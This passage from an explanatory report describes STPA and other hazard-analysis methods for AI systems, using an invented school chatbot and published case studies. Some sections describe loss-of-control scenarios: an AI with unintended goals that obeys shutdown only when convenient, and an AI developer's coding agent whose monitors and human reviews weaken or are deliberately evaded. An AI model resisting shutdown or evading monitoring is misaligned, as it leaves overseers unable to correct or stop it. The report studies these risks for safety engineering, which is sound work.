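Controllers also have rules for choosing what to do. Both rules were sensible here, because reversers should stay locked during flight and more power helps an aircraft stop if the reversers are open. The problem arose because both process models were wrong at the same time.

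Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly. Managers control staff by setting priorities, and governments control companies through laws. Analysts can therefore put people and institutions in the same diagram as the software.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

The analysts begin by asking the people with a stake in a system what they value, and turn each answer into a loss. Take the invented school chatbot, which alerts a weekday counsellor only if a single message scores 80 or more for distress. The company, the school, parents and pupils might agree on three losses:

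- L1: A pupil comes to serious physical or psychological harm.
- L2: A pupil loses friends or misses school.
- L3: A pupil's private troubles reach people who have no need to know about them.

The analysts then look for the hazards that could lead to these losses. In STPA, a hazard has to be something that the designers or operators can influence. A release of radioactive material from a power station is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city is not, because no engineer controls the wind. A hazard also has to be a state that nobody ever wants. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flying is what aircraft are for. The chatbot might have three hazards:

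- H1: A pupil's distress is getting worse, and no adult who could help knows about it. (Leads to L1 and L2.)
- H2: The chatbot keeps strengthening a pupil's bleak view of other people. (Leads to L1 and L2.)
- H3: Staff receive private information about a pupil who is in no danger. (Leads to L3.)

None of these mentions a component. "The alert fails" would be a poor choice because analysts who started from it would look for faults in the alert and overlook the counsellor's timetable.

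The system boundary encloses the things that the analysts can change. If the company did the analysis alone, the counsellor's hours would be outside the boundary, and the company would have to treat them as a condition it can't control. A joint analysis with the school brings the hours inside. The friends who made plans without the pupil are outside the boundary in both cases.

Finally, the analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. H1 becomes "an adult who can help must learn of a pupil's worsening distress within two hours" (the two-hour limit is invented). Another constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution this early. If the analysts wrote "the alert threshold must be lower", they might never consider weekend cover.

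### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback. The same information fits in a table.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School leaders | The counsellor's work | Set hours and rules | Monthly number of alerts | Few alerts mean few pupils in trouble |
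| Company | The chatbot and the alert software | Sets the training, memory, reminders and alert threshold | Ratings and number of chats | Highly rated replies help pupils |
| Alert software | The counsellor's priorities | Sends alerts | Score of the latest message | A pupil who scores below 80 is safe |
| Counsellor | Support for pupils | Contacts a pupil or a parent | Alerts and teachers' remarks, on weekdays | No alert means no emergency |
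| Chatbot | The conversation | Sends replies and reminders | The pupil's messages | What it has stored about the pupil |

The alert is shown as a control action because the school in this example requires the counsellor to contact every pupil named in one. Alerts would count as feedback if the counsellor were free to ignore them. According to Leveson and Thomas, putting an arrow in the wrong category usually matters little, because step 4 also covers missing or late feedback. An arrow only means that a command can be sent, and the counsellor may still fail to act on it.

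Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. A controller may lack the feedback it needs, or feedback may go to a controller that cannot act on it. The school has both problems. The chatbot receives every message the pupil writes at the weekend but cannot visit or phone anyone, while the counsellor could phone but sees none of the messages. The company also lacks feedback it needs, because ratings measure whether pupils liked a reply, not whether they are getting better.

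The causal map of the same chatbot recorded what makes a harm more likely. A control structure adds who is supposed to prevent the harm and what they know at the time.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. It can happen in four ways, and Leveson and Thomas say that this list is provably complete. The table applies them to the alert. (For the last row, suppose that the software also puts a flag beside the pupil's name on the counsellor's screen. A single e-mail has no duration, so this type would not apply to it.)

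| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software sends no alert when a pupil's distress rises over several messages that each score below 80 | H1 |
| Given | The software sends an alert when a pupil who is in no danger quotes a sad song | H3 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software sends its first alert two days after a pupil's distress began to rise | H1 |
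| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The software removes the flag after one calm message, while the pupil is still in distress | H1 |

Each entry names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context matters most because it determines whether sending an alert is safe. The context must describe what is actually happening to the pupil, not what the software's data imply. Step 4 covers the reasons a process model may be wrong.

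The rows also help the analysts judge a quick fix. Suppose the company lowers the threshold to 70. The pupil's last message, which scored 74, would trigger an alert, but not until 23:00 on Sunday, 53 hours after the first message. The change would move the problem from the first row to the third, and would probably add false alarms to the second.

In STPA, analysts assume the worst case and keep an unsafe control action on the list even if another safeguard might catch it. The first row therefore stays, even if the counsellor will see the pupil on Monday. This rule would have been useful at Uber, which accepted one weakness after another because the operator was there to step in.

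The analysts repeat the exercise for every control action in the structure, including those of people and organisations. They might find that:

- the chatbot sends a reminder when each recent chat has left the pupil more distressed (H2)
- the company gives ratings more weight in training when pupils prefer replies that agree with them (H2)
- the counsellor does not contact a pupil when an alert arrived after working hours (H1)

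As before, reversing an entry gives a constraint, but this one applies to a single controller. For example, the chatbot must not send a reminder when recent chats have left the pupil more distressed.

### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

A loss scenario explains how the harm could occur. Leveson and Thomas distinguish two kinds. In the first, a controller gives an unsafe control action because it breaks down, follows poor rules, receives an unsafe command from another controller or has a wrong process model. In the second, the controller gives the right control action but the action has no effect, perhaps because a message is lost or arrives when nobody can act on it.

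In each of these four scenarios, every part of the school's system works as designed.

| Scenario | Requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress rises in small steps and no message reaches 80 | The alert software must take earlier messages into account | Company |
| A message scores 85 on Friday evening, and the alert waits in the inbox until Monday | Somebody must confirm every alert within two hours, and the software must pass unconfirmed alerts to another person | Company and school |
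| A teacher mentions on Friday that a pupil seems low, but on Monday the counsellor finds no alert and sees other pupils first | Staff must not treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a pupil is well | School |
| Pupils give high ratings to replies that agree with them, and the company takes the ratings as proof that the chatbot helps and adds more reminders | The company must measure pupils' welfare by something other than ratings | Company |

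The third scenario is the most interesting because the harm happens only if the school has the alert software. Without it, the counsellor would have acted on the teacher's remark. The causal map did not include this scenario because its links described what the alert does, not what the counsellor concludes when no alert arrives. The analysts found it by asking what could make the counsellor's process model wrong.

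Beginners often write down single factors, such as "counsellor absent" or "threshold too high", instead of whole scenarios. This hides how several factors combine, and Leveson and Thomas call it the most common mistake in step 4.

Each requirement leads back through a scenario and an unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss. If a new head teacher asks why someone has to be on call on Sundays, the school can trace the rule back to the pupil it is meant to protect. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) recommends wording requirements so that staff can test them. For example, the school could send a dummy alert one Sunday and time the response.

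After changing the design, the analysts repeat the steps. Suppose the school puts a teacher on call at weekends and the company sends every alert to both the teacher and the counsellor. The counsellor checks e-mail on Sunday, sees an alert and assumes that the teacher is dealing with it. The teacher assumes the same about the counsellor. The change has created a new scenario in which an alert goes unanswered although no component has failed, so the school needs a further requirement that each alert have one named owner.

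### PHASE: adapting the method to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems to see how well it works for AI. They found that the four steps still worked but needed some changes, which they set out in guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

Analysts have mostly used STPA to prevent deaths, injuries and damage to property or the environment, although the method allows for any loss. PHASE adds losses related to performance, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and sociotechnical losses, such as loss of privacy, justice or creativity. L3, the exposure of a pupil's private troubles, is a sociotechnical loss.

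PHASE also allows for components that switch between controlling and being controlled. Doctors who may ignore a warning system control how it affects the patient, but if their hospital requires them to follow it, the system in effect controls them. Analysts using PHASE draw a separate diagram for each arrangement. Pupils have a similar double role, since the chatbot influences each of them and together they influence the chatbot through their ratings.

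A third change concerns new capabilities that existing safeguards don't cover. Older engineered systems mostly keep the abilities they had when analysts examined them, but AI products change through retraining, updates and new uses. Suppose the company gives the chatbot a voice and pupils start talking to it instead of typing. If the alert software scores only typed messages, it will miss what those pupils say, even though nobody has changed the software. The analysts should therefore repeat the analysis whenever the control structure changes.

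Rismani and colleagues analysed three parts of each system's life, such as data collection, design and use. The table shows how many unsafe control actions they reported.

| System | How it works | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning, Netherlands | Linear regression advises doctors | 33 (9 in data collection, 12 in model development, 12 in clinical use) |
| Insulin dosing, Canada | Reinforcement learning sets doses without a human decision | 17 in the device's operation (no totals for the other two parts) |
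| Image generation for storyboards | Generative model responds to an artist's prompts | 47 (22 in data processing, 16 in combining models, 9 in use) |

The sepsis model predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies before doctors suspect it. One hazard was that its training data might include measurements that existed only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order an extra blood test when they are worried, a model could learn that the test itself predicts the infection. It would do well on old records, but in use its warnings would come after the doctor's own suspicion, when they are no longer needed. Rismani and colleagues also point out that an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could find nothing wrong while a doctor who trusts it too much, or misreads it, makes the wrong diagnosis. (When they did the analysis, the model was running in the background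 and doctors were not yet using it.)

In the insulin case, the software decides how much insulin a pump should deliver, and a sensor reports the patient's glucose level. The unsafe control actions during operation were delivering too much or too little insulin. The diagram also showed that the patient could not send feedback directly to the pump or the software, so someone who felt faint would have to rely on the sensor.

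The design stage revealed that the software could repeat a problem it was meant to solve. Developers wanted personalised doses partly because clinical trials often leave out people from minority groups and people with other illnesses, but the data they use to train the software could leave out the same people.

Image generation revealed more problems between teams. Public demonstrations of these systems usually have one filter to block unacceptable prompts and another to block unacceptable pictures. One team sets the safety requirements and another builds the product. If the safety team is overloaded and delivers its requirements late, the product team may launch with filter settings meant for a different use. The filters then work as configured, but they block harmless prompts or let harmful pictures through. An assessment of the image model alone would not cover this problem.

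The lead author took 10 to 12 hours to analyse one part of the image system. She carried out all three case studies herself, with help from people who knew the systems, and checked the hazards against earlier research and expert opinion. The cases are good evidence that STPA can be applied to quite different kinds of AI. But the study did not follow the systems to see which scenarios happened. Only the image generation case included a comparison with another method, failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part could fail.

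### Applying STPA to reinforcement learning

STPA needs a controller whose actions the analysts can list. A conventional drone has separate modules for navigation, steering and avoiding obstacles. A drone trained by reinforcement learning turns sensor readings directly into movements, so the analysts' diagram may have only one box, containing all the decision-making they want to examine.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by dividing the task instead of the software. It trains the software on the whole mission, then tests it on one phase at a time under increasingly difficult conditions. The example is a simulated drone that delivers a parcel in a forest. Its three phases are taking off and navigating, avoiding obstacles, and landing. One hazard is coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle.

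The published results cover the obstacle phase, and the baseline test included 20 flights. The table shows how often the drone got past a single tree.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The most useful finding is in the first row. Without wind, the drone always got past the tree, but it sometimes came closer than 0.25 metres. It would have passed every trial in a test that counted only crashes. Because the researchers had defined the hazard separately from the loss, they could see that the drone was breaking its safety constraint before it hit anything.

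They traced most failures to steering that was too weak or too strong. To fix this, they proposed training the drone in gradually stronger wind and penalising it for flying too close. They did not publish the results of this retraining, so it is unclear whether it worked.

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions like those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. This seems too generous, because the drone failed 5% of the time at that speed and broke the distance rule with no wind at all. Twenty flights are also very few, since a drone that fails one flight in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row.

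The researchers also did not report how often the drone failed with three trees in wind. The failure rate was 0% with one tree and no wind, 10% with a cluster of three trees and no wind, and 45% with one tree and wind of 9 metres per second. If the two difficulties simply added up, the drone would fail 55% of the time with three trees in that wind, but without that result we can't tell whether they interact.

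### Contested values

STPA can only protect against the losses on its list. Almost everyone counts an aircraft crash as a loss, but people disagree much more about which effects of AI count as harm.

In the image case, Rismani and colleagues drew on the values of artists, engineers and responsible AI staff to list six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The list has no entry for harm to the person in the picture, although the researchers knew that people could use such a system to make sexual images of someone without consent. The analysis instead connects the hazard of an unsafe image to diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. They argue that an explicit list at least makes omissions visible and open to challenge, which is true here, but someone still has to challenge them.

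Who gets consulted therefore matters a great deal. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of algorithms used by public bodies, notes that analysts typically talk to designers, managers, policymakers and operators. It proposes adding people with a less direct stake who are committed to the public interest and have a different kind of expertise. In one of its scenarios, which resembles the Dutch benefits scandal, a model makes an error, nobody can see how it reached its decision, staff trust it too much, and a citizen loses a benefit.

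Consulting more people will not always produce agreement. A parent may want to hear about every sign of distress, while a pupil may stop using the chatbot if it reports to adults. Reviewers can record both losses in STPA, but the method doesn't determine how much privacy is worth giving up for an earlier warning. The school has to decide that, preferably before the company sets the reporting threshold.

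### Opaque models

In step 4, reviewers work out what the controller's process model contains. A school can ask its counsellor, and a programmer can read the rules of an alert. But even the developers of a large neural network have only a limited view of what it has learned. Rismani and colleagues therefore draw the boundaries of their analysis around the work of building and using a model, where people make decisions they can explain. Senczyszyn and colleagues can identify the conditions in which their drone fails, but can't explain why the network steers as it does.

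Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Human reasoning is also hard to inspect, and analysts have used STPA on systems with human operators for years. They can ask whether a pilot gets the right information in time without knowing what the pilot is thinking, and they can ask the same about a neural network.

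The comparison has limits, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. AI may differ from people in its speed and in the scale on which it could deceive. A chatbot can talk to 200 pupils in one evening, while the counsellor can read only a few of the conversations, so a correct human decision may come too late. In a more serious scenario they describe, an AI system has goals that its designers did not intend, and it obeys commands, including a command to shut down, only if obeying does not interfere with those goals. The diagram would still show an arrow from the human to the AI, even though the human would not really control it.

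It is an open question whether STPA would work for an AI far more capable than its controllers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it could still be useful if analysts found that no effective control structure was possible, because this would give the designers a reason not to build the system.

### Open-ended use

Unlike an aircraft's brakes, which have one job, a general chatbot can be asked for almost anything. Analysts who define the system as "use of the chatbot" will struggle to say which hazards anyone can control. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with image generators, so they narrowed the analysis to an artist making a storyboard for a client. They could then examine specific decisions, such as what to type and whether to publish the result.

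But the results apply only to that use. Generating fake news photographs with the same model would need a separate analysis. Analyzing 100 uses at 10 to 12 hours each would take 1,000 to 1,200 hours, and users would still think of others. The school chatbot is easier to analyze because the company knows who will use it and roughly why, although some pupils will probably ask it about medicines or drugs.

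Even a narrow analysis can become large. If five controllers had three control actions each, analysts would consider 15 × 4 = 60 types of unsafe control action, many of them in several contexts. The PHASE guidelines suggest that each unsafe control action usually has two to five loss scenarios, so 60 would produce 120 to 300 scenarios. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), organisations mainly use the method where the possible losses are severe, as in aviation, because it takes so much expert labour.

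Some researchers hope that language models can take over the repetitive parts of STPA. This adds another controller to the system, because a model that leaves out a hazard affects what the engineers fix. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to one such tool and found hazards in it. For example, the tool could e-mail a report with unresolved errors, and someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. A company that uses such a tool should at least have a person check the entries marked "not applicable", because a wrong one removes a whole branch of the analysis and leaves nothing in the report for a later reader to question.

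## Other hazard analysis methods, and how well the methods work

STPA is one of several methods for finding hazards. In most of the others, which are older, an analyst starts with a part of the system and considers how it could fail or stray from its purpose. These methods can represent some interactions, but mostly those the analyst already suspects. The evidence that STPA finds more is encouraging, but weaker than its advocates suggest.

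### Failure tables, fault trees, bow-ties and HAZOP

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts fill in a table with the system's components, each way a component could fail, and the effects of each failure on the rest of the system. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. For the invented school chatbot, a crash of the alert software might score 9, 2 and 3, which gives 54.

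The school's weekend problem doesn't fit naturally into this table, because nothing fails. The alert software ignores messages that score below 80 and the counsellor goes home on Friday, as both are supposed to. An experienced analyst might notice the problem while filling in the effects of some other failure, but the method doesn't prompt anyone to look for it.

A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Suppose the school has put a teacher on call at weekends. Part of its tree might look like this, with invented probabilities:

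- A distressed pupil gets no help before Monday (AND)
  - No adult at the school responds (OR)
    - The software sends no alert: 0.2
    - The teacher on call misses the alert: 0.1
  - No parent notices: 0.25

The chance that no adult at the school responds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The AND gate multiplies this by 0.25, so 7% of distressed pupils get no help. The gate represents a joint cause, since a pupil goes without help only if the school and the parents both miss the problem. It is therefore too strong to say that fault trees miss hazards that arise from interactions, which is one reason *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) rejects them.

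But the multiplication is correct only if the school's misses and the parents' misses are independent. Suppose the school has told parents about the alerts, and some take the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is well. If parents now miss half of the cases that the school misses, the chance of no help is 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14, twice the original figure. An analyst who thought of this could correct the tree, but the tree would not help them notice it. STPA is more likely to reveal the problem, provided the control structure includes the parents, because the analysts then have to ask what each controller believes and why.

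A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with lines connecting it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts draw barriers across the lines to show what should stop each cause or limit each consequence. The diagram is easy to read, but it can make barriers look more independent than they are. A diagram of Uber's test cars would have shown the operator as a barrier on several lines, although all of them depended on the same distracted person.

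Bow-tie diagrams also need a definite event in the middle. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of control over an AI system may not include such an event. A pupil's slow withdrawal from friends may not either.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise from the chemical industry. The team divides a process into sections, states what each section should do, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For "no flow" in a chemical plant, the team asks what could block a pipe and what would happen next. For "more reminders" from the chatbot, the team might ask how a lonely pupil would react to three a day. The guide words resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action.

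HAZOP can find an interaction if the team follows a deviation into other sections of the system, but the team starts with one deviation at a time. HAZOP also needs a clear statement of what each section should do, which is hard to write for a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

### How FRAM treats ordinary variation

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) doesn't require anything to fail or deviate. Analysts list functions, which are things people or machines do, such as "review a change to the software". They describe each function by up to six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, the conditions it needs first, the resources it uses, whatever controls it, and its timing. One function's output may be another's input, resource or control, and variation can spread through these links.

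Hollnagel claims that ordinary variations can combine to cause harm even if each stays within its normal range. Suppose a company has three checks on risky changes to its software, and each check normally misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, 1 risky change in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). In a busy month, each check might miss 20%, which managers would not consider a breakdown. If the misses are still independent, 8 in 1,000 now get through. If the same pressure makes all the checks miss the same changes, as many as 200 in 1,000 could get through.

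FRAM itself produces a description of how variation could spread and doesn't calculate such figures. Analysts ideally base the description on watching people work, because written procedures rarely include the shortcuts people take.

### Three methods applied to an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM, STPA and a third method to a hypothetical AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write and change the company's own software. They based the company on laws, research and leading developers' public documents. It has automated monitoring, human review of the agent's changes, and limits on what the agent can access. The researchers examined how the company could still lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

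The third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), examines a written description of how a system should work. The analysts ask whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility and whether the controllers coordinate. STECA produced about 50 findings. For example, the public documents named someone who could expand the use of an agent, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. The documents also described four safeguards, but not who keeps the rules behind them up to date. Real companies may well have such people, but outsiders can't check.

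Using STPA, the researchers found that an order to stop the agent could come too late even if everyone made the right decision, because approval takes time or a warning waits in a queue. The school's Friday evening alert has the same flaw.

FRAM suggested four ways in which well-designed safeguards could weaken through normal use:

- The same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, staff make sensible exceptions in each area, and all the safeguards loosen together.
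- The company upgrades the model overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one.
- The agent's code gradually becomes the standard for what normal code looks like, so its biases end up in the tests that should catch them.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

These patterns are plausible, and the third is a feedback loop much like the one in predictive policing. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and observed no one, so they couldn't confirm that any of the patterns occur. They dropped two others, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They also had to adapt FRAM, which assumes that technology varies little. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect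 conditions, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors.

The study is good evidence that the three methods produce different findings, and that tests of the model alone would miss most of them. The researchers ruled out the older methods (FMEA, fault trees, bow-ties and HAZOP) in advance and never tried them on the same company, so the study isn't evidence that those methods would have missed the findings too.

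### The aviation authorities' study

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) is the most ambitious evaluation of STPA. It describes a project with about 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

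The experts learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed the standard analyses. The organisers then revealed safety problems that had appeared in use, which neither the experts nor the original teams had known about. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the experts had found real flaws the original teams had missed.

Keeping the problems secret strengthened the design because it protected the analysis from hindsight. But the report doesn't give counts of the flaws the experts found, the flaws they missed or their groundless concerns. Another team using the standard methods might also have found some of the same flaws, because any second look at a system may turn up something new.

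The published results are mostly opinions. At the end, participants answered questions about STPA, and more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed on every question. All of them thought STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. About 70 other FAA staff had given similarly favourable reviews after earlier training classes.

Most of the experts also believed that STPA would catch the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes more reliably than current practice. The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and the pilots could not regain control. The experts' view has some value because they know how certification works, but it is a judgement rather than a test of STPA. They already knew what had happened in the crashes when they answered, and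 some had missed part of the discussion of them.

The 737 MAX case is also less clear-cut than STPA's supporters sometimes claim. The false readings came from a faulty sensor, which is the kind of failure FMEA looks for, although one of the engineers in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* presents the plane as a system in which every component worked as designed. STPA would have been more useful for questioning how much power the software had and how Boeing expected pilots to react.

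### Comparisons between separate teams

Thomas and Van Houdt give better evidence in an appendix that summarises about 60 earlier uses of STPA in aviation. In a few of these, separate teams applied different methods to the same system, so the teams using standard methods served as a kind of control group.

In one comparison, teams of professionals independently applied STPA, fault trees or FMEA to a cooling system that had caused serious incidents in use. The teams did not know about the incidents. Only STPA identified the design flaws that had led to them, which included automation that was unsafe in certain conditions and mistaken assumptions about the operators.

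In another study, separate teams examined software that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One used STPA and the other used functional hazard analysis, a standard method of working out what would happen if each function of an aircraft failed. The researchers distinguished nine kinds of unsafe coordination, for example between controllers. Functional hazard analysis did not cover five of them, which accounted for about 45% of the known scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found, so overall it covered about 25% (0.55 × 0.45). However, this comparison could not have favored functional hazard analysis, because it left out any scenarios that functional hazard analysis found and STPA missed.

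In 2014, Rolls-Royce applied STPA to an aircraft engine control system that had already passed the standard analyses and two years of flight tests. The analysis found a single cause that could lead to catastrophe and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators later approved systems with the same functions on other aircraft without STPA. Twice, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines, and Thomas and Van Houdt write that this happened exactly as the earlier analysis had predicted.

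A prediction made years before the event is much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion afterwards. It would be stronger still if we knew how many of the other predicted causes had led to trouble, because a method that produces a long list of warnings will sometimes be right.

These comparisons come closer to controlled trials than the other studies discussed here. The summaries are second-hand and omit how many teams took part and whether analysts were randomly assigned to methods, so the STPA teams may have had better analysts. The work by Carlucci and colleagues, Google's projects and the research on social harms described below had no control groups.

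### Google's projects

Google has used STPA to prevent failures in its own software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google estimated that fixing the defects they found would likely have prevented at least four major incidents, had the analysis been done beforehand. That is an impressive result for the amount of work if the estimate is right, but the pilot had no comparison group of engineers looking for defects in the usual way.

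Google has expanded the work since then. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) reports that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each had found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to losses. By 2026, one engineer had spent five years applying STPA, and a related method for investigating incidents, to dozens of critical systems, according to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus).

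Falzone and Treynor Sloss use a 2021 failure at Google to explain the approach. A program automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for any service that was not using them all. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a new limit below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the cut to give staff time to object, but it sent no notice that a cut was coming. The cut caused a significant outage.

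The program's algorithm had worked correctly, and the delay was a sensible safeguard. The failure came from two missing or faulty pieces of feedback, one to the program and one to the staff. Google's engineers say they often find that developers have designed the control path carefully but given much less thought to the feedback.

They found a similar flaw in a planned system for showing closed roads on Google Maps. The system would compare each new list of closures with the previous list and add only the differences to the map. The designers had assumed that the previous list always matched the map. But if a request to add a street closed for a parade failed, the street would be on both that list and the next one, so the system would find no difference and never try again. Google Maps would then direct drivers into the parade.

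These examples show that STPA can find real flaws, some before anyone has written the software. To know how many failures it prevents, we would need to compare outages in systems that had an analysis with outages in similar systems that did not, and neither of Google's main accounts does this.

### Social and ethical harms

It is fairly clear what counts as a loss for aircraft and computing services. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues tested whether STPA could also find social and ethical risks, using two machine learning systems as examples.

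The first was a score that doctors and pharmacists in many US states see before they supply certain drugs. States introduced these monitoring programmes to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score is designed mainly to detect drug diversion, meaning the illegal supply or misuse of prescription drugs. The analysts saw that a doctor whose patients have high scores may worry about how this looks and refuse to prescribe an effective treatment. The patient may then turn to a more dangerous source and overdose, even though both of them responded reasonably to the score.

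Jatho and colleagues point out that opioid prescribing fell as states adopted the programmes, while overdose deaths rose. This is consistent with their account but does not prove it, because other things also changed in those years, including the spread of illegal fentanyl. They also say that they found the mismatch between goal and score in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. But those researchers had already published their findings, so the team may have known what to look for.

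The second system was facial recognition for criminal investigations, where the team identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. The team hasn't reported how many of these another method would have found, or how many have led to harm. The two cases are good evidence that analysts can express social harms in STPA's terms, but they don't show whether STPA is better at finding those harms than a well-run discussion among the same people.

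### Different analysts, different results

The results depend heavily on who does the analysis. The team that studied the drug score had five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert, and Jatho and colleagues write that the sociologist's contribution improved both analyses. They think STPA depends on the team's expertise much more than a conventional safety analysis does. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards.

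They reply that every method of this kind relies on judgement, and a structured one at least leaves a record that others can challenge. There is also some evidence of consistency, since Thomas and Van Houdt report that other practitioners with standard STPA training consistently found the engine control system's known flaws when they analysed it. But we can't tell from this whether the practitioners agreed about anything else.

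It is even harder to know whether an analysis has found everything. STPA's list of four types of unsafe control action may be complete, but it applies only to the control actions in the diagram and the losses that someone chose to include. It therefore can't produce the "Comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss" that Google speakers promise in slides for a talk, published by USENIX (2025). Google's engineers say they usually stop after completing about 20% of an analysis, because by then they have found so much to fix.

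Differences between analysts can help estimate how many scenarios have been missed. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the scenarios, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same scenarios, which is likely if they had the same training. But it is more informative than one team's assurance that its list is complete.

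### Time and training

A complete hazard analysis of a large system can be slow, but a partial analysis takes much less time. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a partial analysis by three people who met for about an hour a week to examine a programme for collecting training material on generative AI. The table compares it with two others.

| Subject | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects linked to at least four major incidents |
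| Road closures on Google Maps | 27 hours across five engineers, including repairs | Seven design flaws |
| Training material on generative AI | About 50 hours over four months | An analysis described as accurate but "not exhaustive" |

The Google Maps figure is so low partly because the engineers could fix the flaws by rewriting a design document. The same flaws would have cost far more to fix in a finished product.

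These figures also leave out the time needed to learn the method. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a class where seven people built control structures for seven different systems, and the instructors struggled to understand all of them well enough to help. Google later offered a three-day workshop, which filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came, and most of them did not go on to analyse their own systems. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs an expert facilitator, and that becoming one usually takes years of large projects. For a small company, the shortage of expert facilitators is probably a bigger obstacle than the hours the method takes.

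### Missing probabilities

STPA and FRAM don't estimate how likely a scenario is, which makes it hard to decide what to fix first. Quantitative risk modelling is meant to provide that estimate. Analysts divide a route to harm into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities. According to Carlucci and colleagues, the research organisation SaferAI has done this for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, where researchers have a standard list of the steps in an attack and decades of data.

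Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would not yet work for loss of control of an AI system. There is no agreed list of steps, no catastrophe of this kind has happened, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still too immature to supply the numbers.

Small errors in the estimates also multiply. Suppose a route has three steps with estimated probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying them gives 0.002, or 1 in 500. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 19, a range that a single number would hide.

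Google's engineers consider how many ways a loss could occur and how much it would cost to prevent, rather than how probable it is. The cost is useful, but the number of ways is a poor substitute for likelihood, because one common way can do more harm than ten rare ones. Analysts can also increase the count simply by dividing a scenario more finely.

It is better to use both kinds of method, with STPA to find the scenarios and measurement for the steps that people can measure. Jatho and colleagues did something close to this when they drew on earlier research into drug scores. Of the patients with the highest 1% of scores, only 11% needed the intervention that the score was meant to target. A reviewer needs figures like this to know how often false alarms happen, and the control structure to understand how a false alarm leads to harm.

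### The advocates' role in the evidence

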